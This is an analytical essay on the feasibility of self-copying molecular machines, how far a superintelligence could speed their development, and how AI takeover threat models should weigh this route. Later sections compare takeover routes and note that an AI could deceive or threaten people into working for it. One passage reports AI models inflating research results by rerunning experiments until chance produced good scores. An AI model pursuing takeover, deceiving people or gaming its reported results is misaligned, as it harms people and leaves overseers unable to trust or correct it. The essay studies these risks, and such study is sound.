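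A perfect record over a few hundred trials is weak evidence that a tool is that reliable. Blue and colleagues removed silicon in all 163 trials with their second tool. But a tool that failed 1.8% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 163 trials, so the results are compatible with a failure rate near 2%. At that rate, a sequence of 100 removals would succeed less than one time in six. To show by the same standard that the failure rate was below 7 in 10 million, the team would need more than four million successes in a row, which would take eight years at one trial a minute.

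The 163 trials also tested only whether the tool removed silicon or left carbon behind. Some removals left a loose atom on the surface, so the chance of getting exactly the intended pattern was lower than the measured yield.

The formula treats any failure as fatal, which is roughly right for the most delicate parts of a molecular machine. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, discusses a self-copying machine designed by Merkle, whose working space is enclosed in a graphite sheath of 25 million atoms. One mistake in the sheath could let in contaminants that would ruin the unfinished product. A misplaced atom in a solid block might not change the block's shape much, but Phoenix thinks later operations at that spot would probably fail.

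The formula also treats failures as independent, but they may cluster, for example after a probe is damaged. For a given average yield, clustering leaves more products perfect than the formula predicts. Crowding has the opposite effect, because it lowers the yield as the structure fills up.

### Catching mistakes and discarding bad parts

Checking and repair can make up for a poor yield, as they do when cells copy DNA. If *c* is the share of mistakes that the operator both catches and repairs, the failure rate that remains is

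(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*).

Suppose that *p* is 93% and *c* is 90%. The failure rate per step falls from 7% to 0.7%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 0.07% to about 50%. But for an even chance of completing a million steps, the operator could leave only one mistake in 100,000 unrepaired. Better chemistry would make inspection much easier, because an operator starting from the ribosome's best accuracy of 99.99% could leave about one mistake in 140 unrepaired.

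For carbon on silicon, *c* is still close to zero. The easiest failures to repair would be the nine in which the tool took a hydrogen atom from a neighbouring site and kept its carbon. Achal and colleagues used a hydrogen-carrying tip to put hydrogen back on such sites. If an operator could do the same in an inverted-mode STM, then try again with a new tool, *c* would be 9/24, or 38%. The overall failure rate would fall from 6.8% to 4.3%, and the chance of completing 100 steps would rise from 0.08% to 1.3%. To do much better, researchers would need a way to remove or rearrange carbon that has bonded in the wrong place.

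Another approach is to throw faulty parts away. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes convergent assembly, in which a factory joins small parts into progressively larger ones. It cites an argument that no step has to be very accurate if the factory discards imperfect units along the way.

Building in modules and discarding the failures can save a lot of work. Suppose a factory builds modules of ten steps each, with a 93% success rate per step. About half the modules come out right, so each good one takes about two attempts. The factory then joins good modules eight at a time, succeeds 90% of the time and discards the failures. Six rounds combine 262,144 modules, or about 2.6 million steps, with about four times the work of a process that never fails. A single unbroken sequence of that many steps, at 93% per step, would almost certainly fail.

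The modules have to be short, though. At the same yield, a module of 100 steps would take about 1,400 attempts. Freitas and Merkle cite the researcher Tad Hogg's warning that output in such systems typically collapses quite abruptly once the defect rate passes a threshold. The tests also have to be reliable, because a faulty module that passes will end up in the product.

Sellies and colleagues already do something similar when they replace broken carbon rings before fusing the good ones. To build a stiff solid this way, a factory would have to detach each part from the surface it was built on, test it and join it to others.

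### How long the work would take

Any estimate for molecular tools has to assume a time per operation. One minute is optimistic, since removing a hydrogen atom takes roughly seven. At one operation a minute, a single probe would need about 1,900 years for a billion operations, and ten thousand probes working at once would need about ten weeks. At seven minutes per operation, those times rise to about 13,000 years and 16 months.

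Using many probes also assumes that the work can be divided among them. Ten thousand table-sized microscopes cannot all reach into the same tiny device, so each would have to make separate parts, and something would have to collect and join them.

Speed alone is not the main obstacle. In its precise mode, hydrogen lithography removes about 100 atoms per second, and at that speed one probe would complete a billion operations in four months. It is this fast because the same tip repeats one reaction without stopping for an image, whereas a carbon transfer requires a fresh tool and several images.

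The proposed machines would work much faster than today's microscopes. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives a rate of about 200 operations per second for Drexler's minimal assembler, which is 12,000 times as fast as one a minute. According to Phoenix, Merkle's machine would place a billion atoms in 28 hours, or about 10,000 per second. Its controller would receive no feedback, so it could not detect a mistake.

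Researchers can tolerate a failure rate of several percent because they look at the surface after each attempt. A machine that did not check its work would need to make almost no mistakes. The failure rate for carbon transfers is about seven million times what Drexler's minimal assembler could tolerate. Inspecting after every step would allow more failures, but if each inspection took a minute, it would cancel the gain in speed.

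The Nanofactory Collaboration's *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, last revised in 2024, acknowledges this conflict. It says that early experiments may need testing between steps, but that eliminating those tests is probably key to running huge numbers of tools in parallel.

### How large a self-copying machine would be

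The published designs for self-copying machines contain tens to hundreds of millions of atoms. The table applies the calculations above to three of these designs, counting one operation per atom. Tools that deliver carbon in pairs would need roughly half as many operations.

| Design | Atoms | Failure rate for an even chance of a perfect copy | Time at one operation a minute | Designers' estimate |
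|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's minimal assembler | 20 million | 3.5 in 100 million | 38 years | About a day |
| Merkle–Freitas assembler | 204 million | 3.4 in a billion | 390 years | About 12 days |
| Merkle's 1999 assembler | About 500 million | 1.4 in a billion | 950 years | 28 hours per billion atoms |

More than half of the 1999 machine's copies would have to work for the number of machines to grow, because each machine would make two copies and then destroy itself to release them. Phoenix concludes that its error rate must be below one in 25 million, and probably close to one in a billion. A machine that survived copying could multiply with a lower success rate, but more slowly.

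Smaller estimates usually leave something out. Drexler's four-million-atom arm has no base, power supply or controls. Freitas's 1999 book *Nanomedicine, Volume I* estimates about 16 million atoms for an assembler with two arms, but the machine receives its power and instructions from outside. So do the three machines in the table. None of these atom counts includes the equipment needed to send the instructions or prepare the ingredients.

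None of the designs is complete, either. Phoenix notes that Merkle did not list the chemicals, or even the elements, his machine would need. The atom counts help us judge the scale of the task, but nobody could build a machine from them.

### What the machine needs besides accurate placement

Even a perfect carbon transfer would be only one function of a self-copying machine. The machine would also need:

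- tools that it can reload after each use
- a supply of pure ingredients
- energy
- moving parts
- instructions and a way to carry them out
- a way to release what it has built
- the ability to make every one of its own parts, including the tools.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes how the Merkle–Freitas assembler would meet these needs with 12 subsystems. The machine would float in a liquid containing acetylene. A diamond drawer with a narrow carbon nanotube inside would slide in and out through the wall, bringing in a few acetylene molecules at a time. A reactive site would bond to each molecule to stop it drifting around inside. The machine would combine surplus hydrogen with some of the carbon to make octane, a component of petrol, and push it out through a tube.

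Pressure pulses in the liquid would supply both power and instructions. Each pulse would move a piston, which would pull a ribbon with knobs along it. Depending on its pressure range, a pulse would either only move the ribbon, or step it forward and drive the mechanisms that the knobs had reached. An outside operator would choose the sequence of pulses to steer two tool-holding platforms on telescoping legs. Tools not in use would be kept in a rack.

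About 90% of the machine's carbon atoms would go into a diamond hull 10 nanometres thick, which separates the reactive tools from the liquid. Drexler's minimal assembler would fill its interior with very pure helium. The space is so small that fewer than one machine in ten would contain even one stray molecule.

Releasing the product is hard because the hull has to stay sealed. Freitas and Merkle point out that Drexler gave no method for separating a copy from its parent without disturbing the parent's interior. Merkle's 1999 design avoids the problem by sacrificing the parent. The Merkle–Freitas machine would build its copy in an opening in the hull and ratchet the copy outwards as it grew, using spring-loaded pins to hold it against the outside pressure.

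A machine can copy itself only if it can work with everything it is made of. Freitas and Merkle call this closure, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives a semiconductor plant as an example of something that lacks it, because the plant cannot make another semiconductor plant. Their assembler comes close to closure because it consists almost entirely of carbon and hydrogen. For each copy, it would also take in about a dozen ready-made molecules, which the designers call vitamins, to supply the 30 silicon atoms and 30 tin atoms needed for its tools.

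Laboratory equipment is very far from closure. A scanning probe microscope contains metals, ceramics, wiring and electronics, and depends on pumps and computers. The molecular tools used on silicon can't make more tools or add silicon to the crystal they build on, let alone make a microscope.

Living cells meet all seven needs. For example, cells make all their own proteins, and their enzymes reload transfer RNA with amino acids. They can do this because their parts work in water and assemble partly by themselves. A builder starting from proteins would therefore begin with these functions working, but would have to recreate them for machines made of stiff solids.

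### Why a factory would not have to contain free replicators

*Safe exponential manufacturing*, a 2004 paper by Chris Phoenix and Drexler, argued that molecular manufacturing could produce things in large numbers without machines that float around copying themselves. A factory could contain vast numbers of molecular arms, each fixed in place and doing part of the work. Together the arms could make the parts of another factory, although no single arm could copy itself. The factory would not need to move around or live off natural materials.

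Phoenix's 2003 design shows how such a factory could grow. It starts with one molecular fabricator, a machine that can build devices as complex as itself. About 60 larger devices follow, each with roughly twice the capacity of the one before. In the finished factory, each fabricator makes a block 200 nanometres across, and machinery joins the blocks eight at a time until they form a product a person could hold. The factory is just under a metre wide, makes about four kilograms of products every three hours and uses about 200 kilowatts.

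Each production module in this design has 8,192 working fabricators and 4,930 spares, so it could keep running even if many fabricators failed.

Phoenix calculates that building the whole series could take less than 40 days. This assumes that a fabricator already exists, that it makes a block in three hours, and that every later design works the first time. The calculation therefore leaves out the time needed to develop the first fabricator. But if one existed, large-scale production could follow quickly, because much of the remaining work would be ordinary mechanical design that engineers could do in advance.

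Such a factory would be powerful even if it never copied itself. It could make about 32 kilograms of products in a day, including weapons. Phoenix and Drexler argued that weapons would be easier to build than free replicators and would attract more investment, so they worried more about military competition than about runaway copying.

The factory would still need a source of manipulator arms. If 10,000 probes each placed one carbon atom a minute, they would produce about a tenth of a trillionth of a gram of material in a year. A wafer with ten million probes, each placing 1,000 atoms per second, would produce about six millionths of a gram in a year. No such wafer exists, and only the coarse mode of hydrogen lithography is that fast. To make kilograms, machines would have to build more manipulators over many generations. They could use some parts from chip plants or chemical suppliers, but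 then the factory's growth would depend on those suppliers.

### Which gaps are of degree and which of kind

Some of the remaining requirements extend what laboratories already do, although some of the gaps are enormous. Researchers have placed carbon on silicon, so they can measure the yield and try to raise it. They can also try to build longer sequences, work at higher temperatures, take images faster and run more probes.

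No one has ever met some of the other requirements for a machine that copies itself, so there is no yield or speed to improve. These include reloading a molecular tool, building a stiff three-dimensional part with a probe and detaching it, joining such parts into a working mechanism, and getting the machine to make its own tools.

The Nanofactory Collaboration lists seven milestones for building with diamond. Researchers have achieved versions of the first four on silicon: removing a hydrogen atom by force alone, putting one back, placing a pair of carbon atoms, and carrying out several reactions at or near the same site. The remaining three are a repeatable sequence that produces a new diamond-like structure, a substantial three-dimensional object, and a curved object with strained bonds.

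The list also includes five milestones for assembling finished parts. A probe would have to find and pick up a part, join it to another, set the result down in a known position, insert or thread one part into another, and join two finished products. The fusing of carbon rings comes closest to these steps, but it does not show that a probe can grip a rigid part, turn it over and fit it into a mechanism.

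One experiment can suddenly show that something is possible. Before 2026, nobody had reported using a designed molecular tool to extend one carbon pair with another. That reaction now has a measured yield that researchers can try to improve. A successful reloading experiment would likewise give them a starting point for improving reusable tools. Closure, meaning that the machine can make all its own parts, would take much longer because it requires a reaction for every part.

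Closing some gaps that look like matters of degree may also require new kinds of equipment. Better electronics could speed up today's microscopes, but the designs for self-copying machines rely on arms about a thousandth the width of a human hair, and no one has built such an arm from stiff solids. Reducing the error rate from 7% to one in 100 million may take different reactions rather than more careful use of the present ones. Rare failures could have causes that a few hundred trials would not reveal.

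## How far a superintelligence could shorten the work

Developing a self-copying machine would involve designing, calculating and interpreting results, and a superintelligence could do this thinking far faster than people. It would also involve making things and testing them, which is limited by how fast chemicals react, crystals cool and microscopes scan. How much sooner a superintelligence would finish depends mostly on how many tests it would still need.

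### A simple model of research time

Suppose the thinking would take people *H* years, and an AI thinks *s* times as fast. The project also needs *n* experiments lasting *t* years each, divided among *m* laboratories. Then

total time = *H*/*s* + *nt*/*m*.

Here, an experiment means a whole round of laboratory work, such as making a new molecular tool, mounting it and testing it enough times to learn how well it works.

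The table uses invented values, because nobody knows the true ones. They were picked so that people would need 60 years to build a nanofactory, the shortest time titotal thought it would take. The table assumes 40 years of thinking, five laboratories and three months per experiment.

| Case | Speed of thought | Experiments | Thinking time | Laboratory time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 400 | 40 years | 20 years | 60 years |
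| AI with today's theory | 1,000 | 400 | 2 weeks | 20 years | 20 years |
| AI with better theory | 1,000 | 20 | 2 weeks | 1 year | 1 year |

The two AI cases differ only in the number of experiments. In the last one, better theory lets the AI skip 380 tests whose results it can already predict, and the total drops from 20 years to one. Thinking a million times as fast as people, instead of a thousand, would save only another two weeks. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part took. With 400 experiments, even an infinitely fast thinker would still take a third as long as people.

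An AI could also use more laboratories. Using fifty instead of five would cut 20 years of experiments to two, but only if the experiments can run at the same time. If a project needs a series of *d* experiments, each taking time *t* and depending on the result of the one before, it will take at least *dt*, however many laboratories are used. Forty such experiments of three months each would take at least ten years. Better theory also helps here, because it reduces the number of experiments in the series.

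In the carbon work, the published yields for removing hydrogen, removing silicon and placing carbon come from a total of 763 trials. At about seven minutes each, these would take roughly 90 hours of microscope time, not counting the search for good tools or the preparation of probes. Yet the group worked for more than a decade before publishing its first paper on the tools. Most of that time must have gone into other work, such as synthesis, equipment and designs that failed. It is unclear how much of it was thinking, which an AI could have shortened.

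### Whether a superior mind needs few experiments

Yudkowsky expects *n* to be small. In his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, he argued that people use only a tiny part of the information in what they observe. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. His later view with Soares, that molecular manufacturing is mostly a design problem and needs fairly little testing, is also consistent with a small *n*.

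titotal expects both *n* and *t* to stay large. An AI can learn Go by playing a hundred thousand games a minute, but nobody can run chemistry experiments at that rate. People have to order parts, wait for deliveries, prepare samples and maintain equipment, and much of their effort goes into working out why the last experiment failed. Good quantum-chemical simulations can take days or weeks as well. titotal thought a large robotic laboratory might remove some of these delays, but building one would be a huge project in itself.

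titotal based the 60-year figure on the rate of research in 2023, so it is not a forecast about superintelligence. The discussion of AI mainly covered the next decade or so and assumed no intelligence explosion, meaning a period when AI rapidly improves itself. titotal said only that more advanced AI would speed up research, perhaps less spectacularly than some people expect.

One reader who replied founded and runs a company trying to build molecular nanotechnology. The founder said that existing simulation programs are far too imprecise to find reliable ways of building diamond, and that experiments rarely match the simulations. AI could design better approximations, but it would need new measurements to know which to trust. The founder expected years of laboratory work "whether it's done by a human or a thinking machine".

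Other commenters objected that the weaknesses of today's programs show only what people have managed so far. They argued that a much better mind might find patterns in existing data that everyone has missed, prove new simplifications, or pick a narrow kind of chemistry where simple rules work. One commenter imagined 10,000 of the smartest scientists and engineers thinking for a billion years, with a large but limited amount of computing and practically no experiments, and gave them perhaps a 40% chance of success. The founder put their chance at zero and compared the task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back.

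The laws that govern chemical bonds are well known, and in principle they determine what happens when a given tool touches a given surface. The comparison with fingers is therefore too pessimistic, because the scientists in it know nothing that would help them work out the number of fingers.

But the commenters' list is also incomplete, because some of the missing facts are about particular materials and equipment, such as why only some of the company's tools give good images of hydrogen-covered probes. An AI could list likely causes in seconds, but it would probably need a few well-chosen tests to tell them apart. Better reasoning should therefore reduce *n* by a large factor, but not to zero. The size of that factor depends on how far calculation can replace experiment.

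### What the calculations get wrong

Density functional theory (DFT) calculates the energy of a group of atoms from the density of their electrons, instead of following every electron separately. The theory is exact in principle, but nobody has a usable formula for one term, which covers the subtler ways in which electrons avoid one another. Chemists approximate this term with a formula called a functional, and different functionals give different answers. Even with good ones, errors of around 0.1 eV are common in reaction energies and barriers.

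The carbon-pair tool shows why an error of that size matters. Blue and colleagues calculated that the carbon's bond to the tool's germanium was 0.03 eV stronger than its new bond to silicon, and Cowie and colleagues calculated 0.06 eV. The two estimates came from the same company, yet they differ by as much as the smaller one. At 4 kelvin, an atom's average thermal energy is about 0.0005 eV, so if heat alone determined which bond broke, it would practically always be the weaker one. By either calculation, the tool would then almost never release its carbon. An error of 0.1 eV is more than enough to reverse that prediction, and on prepared sites the tool did release its carbon in over 90% of trials.

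Bond energy is also not quite the right quantity for a tool that pulls. Under tension, what counts is the greatest force a bond can resist. In a standard simple model of a bond, the Morse potential, that force is

*F* = *aD*/2,

where *D* is the energy needed to break the bond and *a* describes how sharply the energy changes as the bond stretches. The two calculated energies differ by only about 1%, so the germanium bond would give way first if its *a* were just 2% smaller. Bonds to germanium are generally longer and softer than bonds to silicon, which may be part of the reason the tool works.

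A fuller simulation matched the experiments better than the bond energies did. Cowie and colleagues used DFT for the atoms near the reaction and a method that needs less computing for those around them, and simulated moving the two sides together and apart. The germanium bond broke and the carbon stayed on the silicon, as in the experiments. The simulation also showed the most common known failure, in which the tool picks up a hydrogen atom from a neighbouring site. But the researchers published the simulation together with the experimental results, so it was not a blind prediction, and it covered only one of several ways the tool's legs can attach.

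The simulation was less helpful with rare events, such as the one-off products that the researchers could not explain. Such events are tolerable when a person is placing a few carbon pairs, but not when a machine has to make millions of transfers. A designer would most need to predict these unexplained failures.

More accurate methods exist, but their computing time rises steeply with the size of the system. The time for ordinary DFT grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons, so doubling the system makes the calculation about 8 times as long. For the method that chemists usually treat as their reference, the time grows as the seventh power, so doubling the system makes it 128 times as long. Chemists routinely use such methods on molecules of about a dozen atoms, so the founder exaggerated considerably in writing that they could handle nothing bigger than helium. But a tool, its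 legs and the silicon on both sides contain far more than a dozen atoms.

The founder also wrote that DFT leaves out van der Waals forces. The simplest functionals do, but corrections have long been available, and the functional that Cowie and colleagues used includes one. The founder's more general point, that a designer often cannot tell in advance which approximation will fail, is much stronger.

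### What machine learning adds

Machine learning can make calculations more accurate or reduce the computing they need. Skala, a functional that Microsoft researchers published in 2025, is meant to be more accurate. A neural network, trained on results from reference methods that need more computing, supplies the term that nobody can write down. Skala's typical error for the energy needed to pull small molecules apart into single atoms is about 0.04 eV, and it needs about as much computing as ordinary DFT. This is an improvement, but the error is still about as large as the difference between the two bonds in the carbon-pair tool. Good results on small, intact molecules also don't guarantee good results for a strained bond between two surfaces.

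A machine-learned force field, a program that predicts the forces between atoms without solving for the electrons, needs less computation, so it can follow many more atoms for much longer. Meta's Open Molecules 2025, a collection of more than 100 million density functional theory (DFT) calculations, gives such programs far more training data than they had before. A force field that reproduced those calculations perfectly would still have DFT's errors.

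Some of these programs work surprisingly well outside their training. The founder mentioned one that learned from crystals but also predicts the behaviour of liquids and gases well. It is hard to know when to rely on such predictions. AlphaFold 2 could learn from a public archive of protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades, and researchers could test it on structures it had not seen. No comparable archive exists for reactions between a molecular tool and a surface. The few hundred published carbon transfers all involve one tool and a handful of build sites, and the company keeps most of its data private.

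### Designing around the errors

If enough reactions have predictable outcomes, an engineer can use those and avoid the ones that are hard to predict. Drexler made this argument for proteins in 1981, when he proposed using only those that fold predictably, and it also applies to molecular tools.

Suppose a fragment can follow the intended route or a rival one with a higher barrier, and heat decides between them. For the rival to win only once in 100 million times, its barrier has to be higher by

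*k*T × ln(10⁸) ≈ 0.48 eV

at room temperature. If the calculations may be wrong by 0.1 eV, a designer can insist on a margin of about 0.6 eV and reject everything else. At 77 kelvin, the margin needed is 0.12 eV plus the same allowance for error. So today's methods may already be good enough to pick out very reliable reactions, provided that reactions with such wide margins exist and the designer has thought of every important rival.

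The company's second tool supports this approach. Replacing the germanium atom with carbon raised the calculated strength of the bond by almost 0.3 eV, and the new tool never lost its carbon atom. Its shorter legs may explain some of the improvement, but a fairly crude calculation had correctly predicted the direction of the change.

The second condition, identifying every rival reaction, is harder to meet. Freitas and Merkle found 354 side reactions for their nine diamond-building tools, and nobody knows how many they missed. The founder wrote that laboratory work had since shown many of their reaction sequences to be wrong, but did not say which ones or how. A superintelligence could search far more thoroughly than people have, but it would still need tests to find failures caused by contamination, damaged tools or anything else it left out of its calculations.

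### titotal's forecast after the 2026 results

In 2023, titotal wrote that placing a single pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard, and that research on building diamond with probes was "fairly dead". Within three years, Cowie and colleagues had placed carbon pairs on silicon hundreds of times and joined some into chains. Titotal's description of the field was already out of date in 2023, because the Ottawa group had been working for years but publishing mostly patents. A commenter pointed out at the time that at least two private companies were pursuing molecular manufacturing.

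titotal was right about the material. The post suggested that if the theorists had studied silicon as well as diamond, they might have produced something that experimenters could use, and silicon is where the carbon transfers succeeded.

The 2026 results do not settle the 60-year forecast, which was for a nanofactory. They complete only a version of the first of the programme's four stages, on a different material from the one planned. The firm that became CBN Nano Technologies was already active in 2008, so that version took at least 18 years. If each of the other three stages took 18 years, they would take another 54 in total. This estimate is very rough, because the stages are not equally hard and a first success often attracts more money and people. The results show mainly that the rate of research was higher than titotal thought, not that the remaining stages will be short.

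### What AI can already do in research

AI is further ahead in calculation than in any other part of science. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from current research in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3, and 46 without internet access. In several cases the researchers first marked its answer wrong, then found that the error was in the expert's solution.

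The problems all had definite answers, and most could be solved by adapting known techniques. Much of the theoretical work on molecular tools is similar, for example calculating whether a new leg will bind or a chain will tip the right way. Chandra and colleagues judged from experience, without measuring it, that the agents were weaker at choosing worthwhile questions and at switching to an easier related problem when stuck.

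AI research is a good test of how agents perform when the work includes running experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much coding agents speed up AI research and where they still perform unevenly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They did well at monitoring training runs but failed about three-quarters of the time at writing complex code for running models.

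Inventing something new was harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI, in which two models each got 3,000 hours of processor time to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for its slower training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Two newer models that already knew of the human method still did not match it, so the models had trouble carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one.

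Both of the original models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical runs until random variation produced a good score, although they identified this effect in their own reasoning. This would be especially harmful in work with molecular tools, where researchers often have to infer the product from an ambiguous image. A person or another system would have to repeat experiments with doubtful results, which would add to *n*.

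These limits apply to models from 2026, and they are changing quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, investigated how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the speedup. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

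A doubling in AI research would not automatically carry over to chemistry, because an experiment on an AI model is a computer program. Agents can start, watch and repeat it without handling anything, and buying more processors increases *m*. In the invented 60-year project, faster thought alone would halve the total at *s* = 4 but could never cut it to less than 20 years. But better AI might also improve the theory of molecular tools, which would reduce *n*.

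### What sets the pace at each stage

A superintelligence could shorten tool design more than any other part of the work. It could run calculations on thousands of candidate molecules at once, because no calculation depends on another. Even simulations that take weeks would not seriously delay an AI with enough computers, as one of titotal's commenters pointed out. The minimum time for tool design is the time it takes to make and test the best candidates, which depends on how many of them fail.

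Making the molecules is slower. The company can vary its tool's legs, central atom and cargo, so a new version doesn't have to start from scratch. But a six-step route takes about a week even if each step takes only a day and works the first time, and often at least one step doesn't. An AI could plan better routes, and robots could test many conditions in parallel and work through the night.

Robotic laboratories already speed up experiments on some materials. In 2023 its developers reported that the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, mostly by mixing and heating powders. Other chemists then disputed whether the system had identified many of the products correctly, so reliable identification was still a problem. Purifying a delicate organic molecule and loading it into a vacuum chamber also takes more varied handling than heating powders.

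Software can already choose moves at the microscope, and language models have repaired tips without help. Better predictions would also save some time. The hydrogen removal that took seven images would have needed only four if the operator had known the right depth in advance, which is less than a twofold saving. A much larger speedup would require scanning faster or no longer checking every step, and skipping checks is safe only when the reaction almost never fails.

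Reliability tests are also hard to shorten by thinking alone. One probe would need eight years of trials to show that a reaction fails fewer than 7 times in 10 million. A thousand probes could do it in about three days, so running many probes in parallel would matter even before manufacturing began.

AI can help design that hardware. OpenAI describes engineers using its models for mechanical drawings, circuit boards and simulation. But an array of probes has to be made in a chip plant, where a batch commonly takes weeks or months. The first version of a new device also rarely works perfectly. At three months per version, ten versions would take two and a half years. A superintelligence might need only two or three versions, but each would still have to be manufactured.

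An AI could start designing the self-copying machine before any of this is finished. The founder, who was doubtful about simulating reactions, thought AI could greatly speed up the design of mechanical parts. If the parts are large and stiff enough and move slowly, no bonds form or break, and calculations that need much less computing power are enough. An AI could therefore have complete drawings of bearings, arms and factories ready years early. It might have to redo many of them once experiments showed which reactions work, because those reactions determine which parts can be made.

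Starting from proteins would improve some of these numbers. Commercial suppliers can make DNA in days or weeks and bacteria can turn it into protein, so *t* is fairly short. A laboratory can test thousands of variants at once, so *m* is large. Structure prediction has already reduced *n* by removing many of the experiments that protein designers used to need. These advantages last only while the machines are made of protein. The step to stiff, dry machines depends on reactions for which no one has any data, so an AI would be as uncertain about *n* as it would be with probes.

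The stages would overlap, but each needs some results from the others. If the longest path through the five stages contained ten dependent experiments at each stage, and each experiment took a month, the laboratory work would take a little over four years, however fast the AI could think. With one experiment at each stage, it would take five months, but only if every design worked the first time. The slowest experiments would be those that come before the first working arm. After that, a test that now takes a day could take less than a minute, because the designs for molecular machines specify hundreds or thousands of operations per second.

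## How much weight threat models should give this route

People who argue about this route are often arguing about different claims. There are three:

- molecular manufacturing is physically possible
- an AI could develop it before people could respond
- an AI catastrophe depends on it.

The laboratory results bear mostly on whether molecular manufacturing is possible, and they make that somewhat more likely. How quickly an AI could develop it depends on how many experiments the AI would need, which nobody knows. Hardly anyone who warns of AI catastrophe thinks such a catastrophe depends on this technology, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that their argument does not.

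The technology matters more to arguments about a sudden takeover. An AI that turned against people today would still need them to run its power stations and make its chips. A self-copying factory could do both jobs, perhaps within weeks, so the AI could act without warning. Without one, the AI would have to wait for robots or keep people working for it, which would give people more time to notice. Governments could change the rules during a takeover that lasted years, but only safeguards already in place would help against one that lasted weeks.

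### Estimating the added risk

If an AI could have taken over in some other way, molecular manufacturing adds nothing to the risk, even if the AI uses it. The added risk is therefore

P(available in the period) × P(used successfully if available) × P(no other route would have sufficed).

The table covers ten years, and all its inputs are invented. It assumes a superintelligence exists at the start and wants to seize power, so the results still have to be multiplied by the chance of that.

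| | Sceptical of this route | Not sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Available within ten years | 2% | 60% |
| Used successfully if available | 20% | 70% |
| No other route would have sufficed | 5% | 30% |
| Added risk | 0.02% | 13% |

The two results differ by a factor of about 600, although none of the inputs is absurd. In the less sceptical case, the AI takes over with molecular manufacturing 42% of the time, but it could usually have taken over without it.

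The inputs also depend on one another. A superintelligence that could get from carbon pairs to a self-copying factory in ten years would probably be very good at hacking, persuasion and biology too, so anyone who thinks the technology could arrive that fast should usually expect other routes to work. If the chance that no other route would have sufficed is 5% instead of 30%, the added risk in the less sceptical case falls from 13% to 2%. But someone who doubts that an AI could take over by any other means might put that chance at 80%, which raises the sceptical result to 0.3%.

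The chance of successful use depends partly on defence. titotal thought people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping an attempt if they looked for one. Another critic of Yudkowsky expects nanotechnology to develop gradually and spread widely, so that people would have much better defences by the time an AI could build such machines. This is plausible if many companies and AIs advance together, but less reassuring if one AI is far ahead of the rest.

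### Routes that need less new technology

An AI that wanted to take over would have to overcome resistance and then keep its computers running. The table compares four routes in general terms.

| Route | New technology needed | Could it replace the people an AI depends on? | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Little or none | No | Gaining and keeping access |
| Engineered disease | Some new biology | No | Laboratory work |
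| Ordinary robots and industry | Cheaper and more dexterous robots | Yes | Building factories |
| Molecular manufacturing | Nearly everything after the first few reactions | Yes | Experiments |

A cyberattack needs the least new technology, because an AI already works through computers. Engineered disease starts from organisms that already copy themselves. Neither would make an AI self-sufficient, and a disease would kill the people who keep the electricity on.

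Robots could do that, though more slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, names control and cost as the main barriers to capable robots. AI progress should improve control, and mass production should lower costs. People would have to help build the first robots, so growth would start gradually. Later, industrial output might double every few years or even every few months. In a podcast interview with Forethought, a physicist estimated that an economy with free labour could double about once a year, even under heavy regulation. At that rate, a robot industry starting at a thousandth the size of the world economy would take about ten years to match it.

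Molecular manufacturing would therefore have an advantage if it could be ready in much less than ten years. But an AI might not need to be self-sufficient before it took control. It could pay, deceive or threaten people into working for it while robots gradually replaced them. So molecular manufacturing is fairly unlikely to be the only route that would work, at least over ten years.

### Whether a failed example should change the conclusion

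In the comments on titotal's 2023 post, one reader replied that an AI would not need diamondoid machines, because highly engineered bacteria could kill everyone. Another reader saw this as a change of argument and offered an analogy. Alice says ten times that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. Bob, a boiler expert, explains why they won't. Alice then says the ship will sink anyway, because it will hit a sandbar. The reader wrote that Alice could still be right, but that Bob's explanation should make people somewhat less confident that the ship will sink, particularly if Alice leads a group that keeps warning that it will.

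A third reader thought the story left out the saboteur. In this reader's version, MacGyver, a television hero known for improvising his way out of trouble, is on board and wants to sink the ship. People keep asking how he could do it. Exploding boilers are just one possible answer, and if that doesn't work, he will try something else. The reader said that someone who put the chance of sinking at 56.4% before hearing from Bob should still say 56.4% afterwards, because any change would be too small to measure.

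The reader who had told the story replied that people had presumably picked the clearest examples of what MacGyver could do. If ten such examples all failed, confidence ought to fall, so one failure should lower it by a smaller amount. The defender of the MacGyver version compared this to chess. Suppose you predict that a master will win from a position and suggest ten moves that might do it. If you play those moves yourself and lose, you have learned very little about the master.

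Some simple arithmetic shows why both sides have a point. Suppose an AI has *n* possible routes, and each works with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If there are ten independent routes, each with a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 97%, and ruling one out lowers it only to 96%. With two such routes, ruling one out lowers the chance from 51% to 30%. The defender of MacGyver was assuming many routes.

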